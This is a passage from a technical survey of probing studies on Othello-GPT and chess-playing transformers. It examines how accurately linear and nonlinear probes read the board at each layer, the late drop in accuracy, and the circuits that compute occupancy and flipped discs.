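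Davis and colleagues want to read every kind of UCI token, so they distinguish five phases: White's starting square, White's ending square, Black's starting square, Black's ending square and the promotion letter. They train a separate probe for each phase, layer and square on the activations at the last five tokens of each game. The first four phases repeat in order, so five tokens in a row cover all four unless a promotion interrupts the cycle. The promotion probes must have had far fewer examples, because two thirds of games have no promotion.

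This method samples each depth of the game in proportion to how often games end there, although Davis and colleagues write that it does so in proportion to how often games reach it. Every game of normal length passes through move 10, but only a game that stops around move 10 contributes a position from that stage. Their probes therefore learn mostly from final positions, where fewer pieces are left and the record is long.

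Final positions are also unusual because many come right after a blunder. Balogh and Jelasity found that 70% of the games in their Lichess set stop before the rules end them, usually right after such a mistake. Using final positions might partly explain why Davis and colleagues' best probes get 95% of the squares right while Karvonen's get over 99%, but the two networks also differ in notation, depth and training data.

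| Study | Tokens the probes read | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | White's moves and Black's moves, with separate probes | every block |
| *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* | every period | mainly after block 6 |
| Davis and colleagues | last five tokens of each game, with one probe per phase | every block |
| Balogh and Jelasity | move-ending tokens | last block only |

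None of these four papers reports accuracy for each kind of token at each layer. Karvonen reports accuracy for every block but does not compare characters. Davis and colleagues trained the probes needed for this comparison, but they report one accuracy per layer rather than separate figures for the five phases. It is therefore unclear whether the late fall in accuracy in their chess model occurs at move-ending tokens, in the middle of moves, or at both.

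### How mixed tokens can change the profile

Suppose a test set contains several groups of tokens, such as the phases of a UCI move, and each group has its own probe. Let w_j be the share of group j in the test set and A_j(k) its accuracy after block k. The overall profile is the weighted average

$$A(k) = \sum_j w_j A_j(k), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The next table uses invented numbers for the last five blocks of an eight-block model, with half of the tokens from each group.

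| After block | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move-ending tokens | 90 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Tokens in the middle of a move | 88 | 94 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Average | 89 | 94.5 | 96 | 95 | 93 |

At the move-ending tokens, where the board is well defined, accuracy rises until block 7 and then stays level. The average peaks one block earlier and then falls by three points, so someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the network discards the board before its output.

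The profile may differ between tokens because the predictions require different information. To predict a move's first square in UCI, the network has to work out which of the player's pieces can move, which depends on most of the board. Once it has read that square, it only has to work out where that piece can go. Training might therefore do less to keep the rest of the board readable in the later blocks. Davis and colleagues report a late fall of about one percentage point, from 95% to 94%. If the four common phases had equal weight, a four-point fall in just one of them would produce this.

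When each group of tokens has its own probe and makes up a fixed share of the total, average accuracy can fall from one block to the next only if accuracy falls in at least one group. When all groups share one probe, average accuracy can fall even if separate probes would read the board as well as before. This can happen if the later blocks store the board in different directions at different kinds of token, so that no single matrix fits all of them.

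The choice of labels can also make probe accuracy fall across layers at a token in the middle of a move. If the last blocks already represent the board after the move, accuracy will fall for a probe labelled with the old board and rise for one labelled with the new board.

A researcher can separate these explanations as follows.

1. Replay every game with a program that knows the rules. For each token, record its phase, the move number, the player to move and the last completed board. For each square, also record how many moves ago its colour or occupancy last changed.
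2. Divide the data by game into training and test sets. Take equal numbers of positions from each phase and each range of move numbers, and leave out the first position.
3. After every block, train one probe for each phase with the same number of examples, and one shared probe on all phases together. Use the same type of probe throughout.
4. Plot a profile for each phase, both for all squares and for occupied squares only. Calculate the late fall separately for each curve.
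5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole games, as Cao and colleagues do for most of their results. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make small differences look more certain than they are.
6. Average the separate profiles with the shares of the original test set, and compare the result with the profile of the shared probe.
7. For tokens in the middle of a move, train a second set of probes with the board after the move as the label.

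If probe accuracy stays flat across layers at the move-ending tokens but the average from step 6 falls, the fall comes from the other tokens. If only the shared probe's accuracy falls, the network still stores the board but has changed how it does so at different tokens. A fall at the move-ending tokens, measured with a probe trained only on them, would need to be explained by how the network turns the board into a move.

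The same steps also work for Othello if groups of move numbers replace the phases. Davis and colleagues needed only about eight hours on a laptop's graphics processor to train their probes for all 12 layers and five phases.

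## Measuring the rise, the peak and the fall across layers

After Othello-GPT's last block, a nonlinear probe with absolute labels gets 95.4% of the squares right, 2.9 percentage points less than one block earlier. A linear probe with relative labels gets about 99.5% after the same block, at most 0.1 points below its peak. The measured size of the late fall therefore depends heavily on the probe and labels used. The published results are also hard to compare layer by layer because researchers number the blocks differently.

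### Finding the block behind each number

Li and colleagues number their results from 1 to 8, one for the activations after each of the eight blocks, and so do Hazineh and colleagues. Cao and colleagues count from 0, so their layers 5, 6 and 7 are blocks 6, 7 and 8.

The columns in Nanda and colleagues' table are harder to match to layers. There are eight, labelled x⁰ to x⁷, and the paper defines x⁰ as the embedding, the vector before any block has added to it. By this definition, the table starts before block 1 and stops after block 7. That reading fits the rows for absolute labels but not the row for relative labels.

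At the embedding, no attention head has brought in earlier moves, so the vector holds only the latest move and its place in the game. A probe there should do barely better than a guess from the move number, which scores 61.8%. The two absolute rows start at 62.2% for the linear probe and 63.4% for the nonlinear one, as one would expect at the embedding. The second entry in the nonlinear row, 88.6%, is almost the same as the 88.7% that Li and colleagues measured after block 1.

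The relative row starts at 90.9%, which is too high for the embedding. A probe that gives the right state for 90.9% of squares must also tell empty squares from occupied ones at least that often. On that easier distinction, the probe trained by Nanda and colleagues scored only 76.8% at the embedding and 98.9% after the first block's attention heads had added their output. The relative row also matches the profile of Hazineh and colleagues, which starts after block 1, to within 0.1 percentage points in every column.

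So the relative row almost certainly covers blocks 1 to 8, while the absolute rows cover the embedding and blocks 1 to 7. This is an inference from the numbers, since the paper doesn't mention a shift between its rows. If it is right, the table has no absolute result for the last block. The nonlinear row ends at 98.3%, 0.4 points below its peak, and a reader who took that final figure for the last block's result would miss the much larger drop that Li and colleagues found there.

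For chess, Karvonen reports a peak at "layer 6" in his 8-block model and says that the 16-block model doesn't reach similar accuracy until "layer 12". Judging by his code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, these numbers count from 1. The file names of the saved board probes contain the numbers 5 and 11, and the code uses TransformerLens, a library that numbers blocks from 0, so the peaks are after the sixth and twelfth blocks. Karvonen doesn't always count from 1, however. In a caption about edits to single layers, he writes "layer 4" for the result in column 5.

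### Eight blocks of Othello-GPT

The next table gives the percentage of squares read correctly after each block, counting blocks from 1. Li and colleagues report error rates, converted here to accuracies. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network on random games, and the other studies of the synthetic model use the weights Li and colleagues released.

| Network and study | Labels and probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
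|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Nanda and colleagues | relative, linear | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Own model, Hazineh and colleagues | relative, linear | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Synthetic, Cao and colleagues | relative, linear | – | – | – | – | – | 99.40 | 99.48 | 99.43 |
| Synthetic, Li and colleagues | absolute, nonlinear | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
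| Synthetic, Nanda and colleagues | absolute, nonlinear | 88.6 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 | – |
| Championship, Li and colleagues | absolute, nonlinear | 87.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| Untrained, Li and colleagues | absolute, nonlinear | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Synthetic, Li and colleagues | absolute, linear | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
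| Synthetic, Nanda and colleagues | absolute, linear | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 | – |
| Championship, Li and colleagues | absolute, linear | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Untrained, Li and colleagues | absolute, linear | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

Disc placement alone would allow about 81% accuracy. With relative labels, the probe closes roughly half of the gap between that baseline and 100% after block 1, and about nine tenths of it by block 4.

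In the profile of Hazineh and colleagues, the error rate falls from 9.2% after block 1 to 5.2%, 2.9%, 1.7%, 0.9% and 0.5% after blocks 2 through 6. Each of these five blocks removes between 41% and 47% of the errors left by the one before it. The average board has 5.9 wrong squares after block 1, 1.1 after block 4 and 0.3 after block 6. This steady progress is harder to see in a plot of accuracy, which rises only from 98.3% to 99.5% over blocks 5 and 6. The improvement stops after block 6, though Nanda and colleagues found a further small gain in block 7 of the synthetic model.

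The nonlinear probe with absolute labels improves more slowly. Its errors shrink by about a third in each of blocks 2 and 3, by 25% to 29% in each of blocks 4 to 6, and by only 6% in block 7.

The linear probe with absolute labels is a poor measure of the rise because its accuracy can't get far past 75%. In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, it scores between 74.9% and 75.8% after every block. In the synthetic model, Li and colleagues' linear probe peaks after block 3 and their nonlinear probe after block 7. Both probes use the same activations and labels, so the four-block difference comes only from the choice of probe, and a claim that the board is "most readable" at some depth needs to name the probe.

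Comparing numbers across studies is riskier than comparing blocks within one. Li and colleagues got 79.6% at best with an absolute linear probe, and Nanda and colleagues got 75.0% with the same type of probe on the same network. The 4.6-point gap is larger than any late fall in the table, and neither paper explains it. The two groups' nonlinear probes differ by up to 1.1 points after the same block.

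### The size of the late fall

The table below compares each profile's peak with its last block. The final column expresses the error rates as the number of wrong squares on a 64-square board.

| Profile | Peak after block | Peak (%) | Last block (%) | Fall (points) | Wrong squares, peak to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, absolute, nonlinear | 4 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 3.0 | 6.0 to 7.9 |
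| Synthetic, absolute, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | 7 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Synthetic, absolute, linear (Li and colleagues) | 3 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 2.7 | 13.1 to 14.8 |
| Untrained, absolute, linear | 1 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 2.2 | 17.1 to 18.5 |
| Untrained, absolute, nonlinear | 2 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 16.9 |
| Hazineh and colleagues, absolute, linear | 2 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 0.9 | 15.5 to 16.1 |
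| Championship, absolute, linear | 4–5 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 0.7 | 15.1 to 15.6 |
| Synthetic, relative, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Synthetic, relative, linear (Cao and colleagues) | 7 | 99.48 | 99.43 | 0.05 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Hazineh and colleagues, relative, linear | 6–8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 0.32 to 0.32 |

Every profile with absolute labels falls, including those of the untrained network. The profiles with relative labels are flat or almost flat over the last three blocks. None of these eight-block Othello profiles rises all the way to the output.

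The 2.9-point fall in the synthetic model is substantial. The number of wrong squares per board rises from 1.1 to 2.9, and accuracy after block 8 is about what it was after block 3. If errors were independent between squares, the share of boards with no wrong squares would fall from 33% after block 7 to 5% after block 8. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so both shares are likely to be higher, but the drop would still be large.

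With relative labels, the same arithmetic applied to Cao and colleagues' figures gives 72% of boards without an error after block 7 and 69% after block 8. That is about one more wrong square for every 31 boards after block 8 than after block 7.

Both falls come from the same network, and after block 8 a single matrix still recovers who owns each disc on more than 99% of squares, so the larger fall can't mean that the last block erases the board. The nonlinear probe has to convert that ownership into black or white, and it does this less accurately, possibly because the last block weakens the record of whose turn it is.

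The absolute linear probe's drop is weaker evidence of learning, because it is 2.7 points in the synthetic model and 2.2 points in the untrained control. Most of it may therefore have nothing to do with training. The nonlinear probe's drop differs more clearly between the two networks. The probe loses 2.9 points in a single block on the synthetic model, but 1.0 point over six blocks on the untrained one.

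Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move flipped. The F1 score peaks at 97.1% in the sixth column of their table and falls to 96.3% in the eighth. This 0.8-point drop is several times as large as the drop for the relative board probes. They trained both sets of probes with the same setup, so the columns probably stand for blocks 1 to 8 here too. If so, the flip probes peak one block before the board probes do.

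### Is the fall larger than the noise?

In Li and colleagues' 100 repetitions with different seeds, the nonlinear probes' results on the synthetic model had a standard deviation of 0.05 points after block 7 and also after block 8. If the runs are independent, the difference between two such results has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. The 2.9-point fall is about 40 times that, so random variation in fitting the probes can't explain it. The championship model's 3.0-point fall is about as certain.

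The exact position of the peak is less certain. In the synthetic model, blocks 6 and 7 differ by only 0.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05 points, so one pair of runs could easily reverse their order. Nanda and colleagues found the peak after block 6 using the same type of probe on the same network, but the safer claim is that the nonlinear profile peaks after block 6 or 7.

Repeating a probe with new seeds doesn't remove errors that every run shares, such as the possible leak between Li and colleagues' training and test positions. Nanda and colleagues avoided this leak and scored even higher after each of blocks 2 to 6, so the leak probably matters little here. The evidence for the large fall after block 8 still comes from only one study, because Nanda and colleagues' nonlinear results appear to stop one block too early and the other two groups used only linear board probes.

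It is unclear whether accuracy on the relative labels falls at all. Cao and colleagues tested their profile on 1,000 held-out games, or 58,000 positions, which gives 3.7 million square labels per block. If these labels were independent, a difference of 0.05 points would be far outside sampling error. But labels from the same game are related, and the paper gives no uncertainty for these three accuracies.

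The measured accuracy also depends on how the probe is fitted. For a separate comparison in the same paper, Cao and colleagues trained another linear probe after block 6, with its own training recipe and test positions. It scored 99.37%, compared with 99.40% for the one in the profile. The change of procedure thus moved the result by 0.03 points, more than half of the late fall. The tensor product probe, which has fewer free weights, scored 99.20% at the same block. Switching between the two types of probe changes accuracy by more than three times as much as the last block does.

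Nanda and colleagues' scores rise and fall across the layers in the same order as those of Cao and colleagues, and both peak after block 7. This makes the tiny fall in the synthetic model somewhat more believable. Nanda and colleagues label discs as "mine" by odd and even moves, while Cao and colleagues replay each game to account for forfeits. Their accuracies for the last three blocks still agree to within 0.12 points, so the odd-even shortcut seems to have made little difference here.

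The network of Hazineh and colleagues shows no fall at one decimal place. They trained it separately, so it also gives some evidence of how much networks vary between training runs. Up to block 8, its relative profile stays within 0.1 points of Nanda and colleagues'. The steep rise and the high plateau are therefore well replicated, but a fall of 0.05 points is too small to replicate at this precision.

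To settle whether the small fall is real, one could fit the probes for blocks 7 and 8 many times, with the same games and settings for both, and compare the results game by game. The games should come from a wide range of the available data. Cao and colleagues warn that changing the seed doesn't provide this range in their setup. Their program shuffles only a small part of a sorted file, so every seed draws games from the same first percent or two of the collection.

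### Random games and human games

The two Othello networks of Li and colleagues have the same architecture, but the accuracy of reading the board changes differently across their layers. In the model trained on random games, accuracy rises until block 7 and then drops sharply. In the championship model, it peaks after block 4 and then falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points in the four remaining blocks, ending at 87.6%, barely above the 87.2% after block 1.

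In an appendix, Li and colleagues write that accuracy "peaks at midway" and compare this to language models, where linguistic properties are easiest to read from the middle layers. That description fits the championship model but not the synthetic model, for which their main results show the nonlinear probe is most accurate after the seventh of eight blocks.

The training sets differ in at least two ways. Human players choose moves for strategic reasons, so a network trained on their games has to predict more than which moves are legal. The synthetic model also had almost 180 times as many training games, 20 million compared with about 112,000 for the championship model. Training a model on an equally small set of random games would help separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues didn't do this.

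Karvonen's chess results suggest that training on human games doesn't by itself prevent a network from representing the board accurately. Linear probes recover more than 99% of the squares from his networks, which trained on far more human games than the championship Othello model did. This fits Karvonen's suspicion that the championship model's problem was its small dataset, but chess and Othello differ too much for it to show that more human games would have fixed that problem.

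It is also unknown whether the championship model's fall would shrink with relative labels, as it does in the synthetic model. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their linear methods on a model trained on human games, but he gives no accuracies by block. If relative labels also fail there, the championship model's low scores are due more to an incomplete representation of the board than to the choice of labels.

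### How depth moves the peak

Karvonen's two chess models differ only in depth, so they give a direct comparison.

| Chess model | Best accuracy | Wrong squares | Block of the peak | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks | 99.1% | 0.58 | 6 | 75% |
| 16 blocks | 99.6% | 0.26 | 12 | 75% |

In the paper, the deeper model first reaches an accuracy similar to the shallow model's peak at block 12, and Karvonen used the probe on that block for his detailed scores. The deeper model takes twice as many blocks as the shallow one to reach that accuracy, though it ends up with fewer than half as many wrong squares. Karvonen had expected the most efficient network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining blocks to choose the move.

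The extra depth helped most with the opponent's pieces. The F1 score rose from 0.980 to 0.997 for pawns and from 0.973 to 0.987 for rooks. Scores for the player's own pieces were already higher in the shallow model, and the score for the player's pawns fell from 0.997 to 0.994 in the deeper one.

Shallow Othello networks follow a different pattern. Hazineh and colleagues trained models with between one and eight blocks, using either one or eight attention heads per block. Accuracy after a given block was similar however many blocks came later. After the first block, for example, it was about the same in models with one, four and eight blocks. A four-block model that followed the eight-block curve would end near 98.3%, with its best score at the last block and no late fall. This is an extrapolation, because they show the curves for these models only in a graph.

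The two findings need not conflict, because they cover different ranges of depth. In Othello, adding blocks to a very short network extends the end of the profile without changing its beginning, whereas in chess, going from 8 to 16 blocks stretches the profile. One possible reason is that a network with few blocks has to use each one fully to get the moves right, while a network with more blocks than it needs can spread the same work over more of them. One could test this by training Othello models with 12 or 16 blocks and checking whether accuracy after block 4 falls.

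Board-reading accuracy peaks after block 6 or 7 of 8 in the synthetic Othello model, and after block 4 in the championship model. "The board is complete by block 6" therefore describes only one network, and two models don't establish that the peak always lies three quarters of the way up.

### Chess accuracies near the output

Karvonen says board accuracy in both chess models is highest in the middle to late layers, so it doesn't keep rising to the output. He graphs the values after the later blocks without printing the numbers, which leaves the size of any late fall unclear. The best accuracies, 99.1% and 99.6%, are peak values, not results for the final block.

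Karvonen's probes for player skill do reach their best score at the final block, with 88.6% for the 8-block model and 90.5% for the 16-block model. They classify whether the white player's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, is below 1550 or above 2050. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill in parallel with the board and uses the estimate at the end to choose among possible moves. Near the output, one property can therefore become easier to read from the residual stream while another becomes harder.

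The accuracy of skill probes also rises with depth in the untrained chess models, where the best scores are about 70%. Karvonen calls this peculiar and doesn't explain it. In Li and colleagues' untrained Othello network, the accuracy of the board probes falls with depth. So even without training, accuracy can rise or fall across layers, depending on the network and on what the probe predicts. Explaining a late change therefore requires an untrained baseline for every block, since a single baseline would hide this trend.

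Davis and colleagues do report accuracy in late layers for their 12-block chess model. It falls from 95% to 94%, which raises the number of wrong squares per board from about 3.2 to 3.8. This fall is much larger than the one for relative labels in Othello, but the chess figures are averages over several kinds of token.

Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last block of their chess models, so their results show how much of the board can be read at the output but can't show a rise or fall across layers. For the model trained in the ordinary way on Lichess games, a linear probe fitted after training scored 97.0%, which is 1.9 wrong squares per board. The gap between this score and Karvonen's 99.1% doesn't measure a late fall, because the networks, notation and labels all differ.

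For some of their other models, Balogh and Jelasity trained the board probe together with the network. The probe's errors then also adjust the network's weights, so training directly rewards the last block for keeping the board readable. A high score from such a probe shows that the final vector can hold both a board and a move prediction. Only a probe fitted to a network frozen after training can show whether next-token prediction alone leaves the board in that vector.

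## How the early and middle layers build the board

After block 4 of Othello-GPT, a linear probe with relative labels misclassifies only about one square per board. To represent the board this accurately, the network has to compute which squares hold discs, who placed them, and which discs were flipped by later moves. Researchers have a fairly complete account of how it computes which squares are occupied. They also have good evidence that it represents flips, but they have traced only small parts of that computation.

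### Which squares are occupied

A square outside the centre is occupied if a move there appears in the record so far. To track occupancy, the network only has to copy earlier moves to the current position in the sequence, which a single attention layer can do. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose occupancy probe rose from 76.8% on the embedding to 98.9% after the attention heads of block 1, before that block's MLP.

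The first figure requires no memory of earlier moves. Suppose a decoder marks the four centre squares and the latest move as occupied, and calls every other square empty up to move 30 and occupied after that. Over a full-length game, it would get about 77% of the squares right. Attention therefore accounts for almost all of the jump to 98.9%.

The weights show how the copying works. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by a head's value and output matrices to get the vector that the head adds at other positions when it attends to that move. The cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so attending to a move pushes its square away from "empty".

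An unsigned research note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, follows the signal through individual heads on 50 games. The third head of block 1 carries the move made one turn ago, and the fourth carries the move made two turns ago. Other heads attend to every second move further back. The note conjectures that these supply the remaining moves, but it examines only the third and fourth heads in detail.

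The latest move needs no copying because its embedding is already at the current position. For each of the 60 playable squares, the MLP of block 1 also has a neuron that fires when a player has just moved there, and this neuron pushes the square further from "empty". Before the MLP, the probe still gets about 0.7 squares per board wrong. Many of these errors could be on the latest square, which still lacks this extra push, but neither study tested that.

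### A first estimate of ownership

Five of the eight heads in block 1 attend only to one player's moves, according to Nanda and colleagues. With each new move, these heads switch between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves. The labels "mine" and "yours" swap at the same time, so each head always copies moves from the same relative side, such as the player about to move. Its output can go directly into the "mine" or "yours" direction, without the network having to multiply a disc's colour by the player to move.

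Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of an eight-block model by what they attend to. The table gives the percentage of each block's heads in each category.

| Block | Moves by the player to move | Moves by the other player | Last one or two moves | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
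| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

One head is 12.5% of a block, so a value like 87.0% can't come from simply counting heads, and the paper doesn't explain how such values arise. Its text also claims that blocks 1 to 4 contain only one-player heads, but the table supports this only for blocks 3 and 4. Still, one-player heads make up at least 87% of blocks 3 to 6 and only about a quarter of blocks 7 and 8, so their share drops at about the depth where the board stops improving. One-player heads in the early blocks attend to the whole record, while those in later blocks attend mostly to recent moves.

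The two papers may not be independent evidence for the heads in block 1, because both may describe the weights that Li and colleagues released. Both report three heads for the player to move, two for the other player and three that fit neither group, after adjusting for what seem to be opposite uses of "my" and "your". The numbers of the heads that Hazineh and colleagues give as examples also match, and head numbers should not match across separately trained networks except by chance. However, Hazineh and colleagues also found one-player heads in a one-block model.

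The probe's score of about 91% after block 1 is well above the 81% placement baseline, so that block must supply information beyond who placed each disc. Some of this information may be simple correlation. The heads add up contributions from moves all over the board, and a recent opposing move near a disc makes it more likely that the disc has been flipped. A probe can use this correlation even if the network hasn't worked out any particular capture.

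The first estimate is more reliable for some squares than for others. A corner disc can never flip, so it still belongs to whoever placed it, while discs near the centre may flip many times. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained sparse autoencoders on each block and looked for features that identify the state of a square. Consistent with this difference, the best features after block 1 were concentrated on corners and edges, and after blocks 2 and 4 they also covered the centre. This shows where the clearest features are, but it doesn't directly measure how accurately each square can be read.

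### Why the network can't replay the game

Replaying the game would take about one block per move, because block k at position t can draw on earlier positions only as they stood after block k − 1. If every board B had to be computed from the finished board before it, the network would have to follow

$$B_t^{k} = \mathrm{update}\left(B_{t-1}^{k-1},\, m_t\right)$$

where m_t is move t. Eight blocks would then be enough for only about eight moves. The same limit applies to smaller boards. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about an eight-block model of Othello on a six-by-six board, puts the requirement at 31 layers, although the probes there level off after about five.

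Reading the finished board from position t − 1 doesn't help position t either. If that board is complete after block 6, position t can first read it in block 7, but by then position t has built its own complete board in the same six blocks.

The network can get around the limit because many flips don't depend on one another. In the opening f5, f4, d3, Black's move to f5 flips e5 and White's move to f4 flips e4. Neither flip affects the other, so a network could work out both at once. Black's move to d3 then flips e4 back, which is possible only because White's move had turned it white. The three moves therefore need only two rounds of computation.

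Ownership can also be written in a form that suits attention. The owner of square q after move t is the player who made the latest move that placed or flipped a disc there:

$$\mathrm{owner}_t(q) = \mathrm{player}(s^*), \qquad s^* = \max\{s \le t : \text{move } s \text{ placed or flipped } q\}$$

A block could estimate the flips caused by every move at once, using each position's current estimate of the board. The heads of the next block could carry these estimates to later positions and correct the boards there, which would improve the next estimates of the flips. The number of blocks needed would then depend on the longest chain of flips that rely on one another rather than the length of the game.

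This scheme is a conjecture about Othello-GPT. *othello gpt 1* similarly proposes that the network starts from the squares a move could capture and narrows them down over several layers, but does not confirm it. Some random games probably contain chains too long for eight blocks, and the network would have to approximate those. One could test the idea by computing the chain length for each square and checking whether squares with longer chains become readable in later blocks.

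### The flipped feature

Othello-GPT represents flips separately from ownership, at least in the sense that a linear probe can read them. If the columns in Nanda and colleagues' table stand for blocks 1 to 8, their flip probes had F1 scores of 74.8, 85.8, 91.6, 94.8, 96.4, 97.1, 96.8 and 96.3.

The flip probe's shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 43% in block 2, 41% in block 3 and 38% in block 4, then by 31% and 19% in the next two. The board probe's errors fall at a similar rate over the same blocks, as one would expect if the flips and the board each help to correct the other. If the network completed the flips before putting the board together, the flip probe should level off well before the board probe.

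In the six-by-six model, probes for the board before the latest move did almost as well as probes for the current board. This might look like a sign of move-by-move updating, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Let r be +1 for a disc of the player now to move, −1 for an opposing disc and 0 for an empty square. Let f mark the discs that have just flipped and n the square just played. Then, with both boards seen from the same player's side,

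$$r_t = r_{t-1} - 2f_t - n_t$$

Any vector that linearly encodes the current board, the flips and the latest move also linearly encodes the previous board. The previous-board probe therefore adds little evidence about how the network reached its result.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the "flipped" feature affects the predicted moves. They chose a disc that had just flipped, subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.486 errors with the edit and 1.686 without it. But a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved, so the "flipped" and "yours" directions probably overlap, and subtracting one would also weaken the other. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effects of the two features.

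*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a blog post based on a bachelor's thesis, removes this overlap by making the flipped direction orthogonal to "yours". It describes captures with rules that specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the square of the disc at the far end. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* credits this work with identifying circuits that carry changes of ownership from one position to later ones. The parallel scheme would need such circuits.

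### One capture followed through the blocks

A second unsigned note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, looks at the square c4 at the sixth move of a test game. The latest move was a4, an edge square in line with b4, c4 and d4. If the move captures along this line, b4 flips, and c4 either flips too or already holds the mover's disc at the far end of the capture. Either way, b4 and c4 now belong to the player who moved, so they are "yours" from the next player's perspective.

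1. The embedding identifies a4 as the latest move, and the neuron for a4 in the MLP of block 1 fires.
2. Three other heads in block 1 bring in the information that b4 already has a disc. Without it, another neuron would fire and block step 4.
3. After block 1, the probe gives "mine" and "yours" about equal probability on c4.
4. In the MLP of block 2, neuron 421 responds to the signals for a4 and pushes b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". Other neurons push the same way, and the probe now reads c4 correctly.

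Neuron 421 accounts for about 37% of the change on c4, and the move to a4 accounts for about 60% of that neuron's activation, so the path from a4 through this neuron explains roughly 20% to 25% of the change. Two more neurons, which also push several squares in the line towards "yours", account for another 30% of the MLP's contribution.

Across the 50 test games, neuron 421 behaves as if it followed this rule: if a player has just moved to a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, mark b4, c4 and d4 as "yours". Block 2 can apply the rule because it needs only the latest move and the occupied squares, which are both available by the end of block 1, well before the network has determined the colours.

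Because the rule ignores the colours, it can also be wrong when a move to a4 captures in another direction. In six of the 50 games, b4 or c4 was empty and the neuron correctly did not fire. It fired in the other 44, where the rule was right about both squares in 37 (84%) and wrong about b4 or c4 in seven. The probe gave the correct owner after block 2 in one of those seven games, after block 4 in four and after block 5 in two. An early rule can therefore raise average accuracy while leaving mistakes for later blocks to fix, which helps explain why the profile rises gradually.

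### How much of the network works this way

The note's author conjectures that the network builds the board from very many rules like this one, an idea called a "bag of heuristics". One traced rule is weak evidence for this. The example came from the first move in the game where the readout of a square nearly reversed between blocks, and the author traced the b4 condition but not the c4 one. Fifty games is also a small sample for finding exceptions.

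*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automatically fits a decision tree to every neuron in whole layers. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the squares it flipped. The trees are fitted on 6,000 games, and each checks at most four conditions in a row. A small tree that predicts accurately is a readable rule for when the neuron fires.

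The study's most prominent figure comes from block 6, where the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the neurons in blocks 6 and 7 respond to patterns that make a move legal, so this figure doesn't explain much about how the model builds the board. The earlier blocks, which do most of the board computation, had fewer neurons that fit a rule.

The method may also be less suited to those blocks. Its inputs describe the true board, but a neuron in block 2 can respond only to the incomplete and partly wrong board available at that depth. A neuron that follows a simple rule about that board could look irregular when compared with the true position. Four questions are also too few for some long captures, and because the method examines neurons one at a time, it would miss a computation spread over several of them.

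The study contains direct evidence of neurons that update the board after a flip. It ranked neurons by how well their trees identified flips on the square g2. Of the top four, two wrote "yours" on g2 and the other two had different functions related to that square. A neuron that fires when a disc flips therefore may not update the disc's owner, so one also has to check what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

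### What happens when two games share the same moves

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied the question of depth by training eight-block transformers on two games at once. One model learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost discs in a line. Both games use the same rule to decide whether a move is legal, so the same sequence of moves can be legal in both but lead to different boards. The boards first differ when a move captures at least three discs in one line.

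The MLP in block 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two boards differ. Its output along the direction that separates the two possible states averages 2.16 on those squares and about zero on the others. The network could hardly pick out these squares without a good estimate of the earlier captures, so it must have computed much of the board by block 4. On these squares, the probes for the variant's board were most accurate after block 5.

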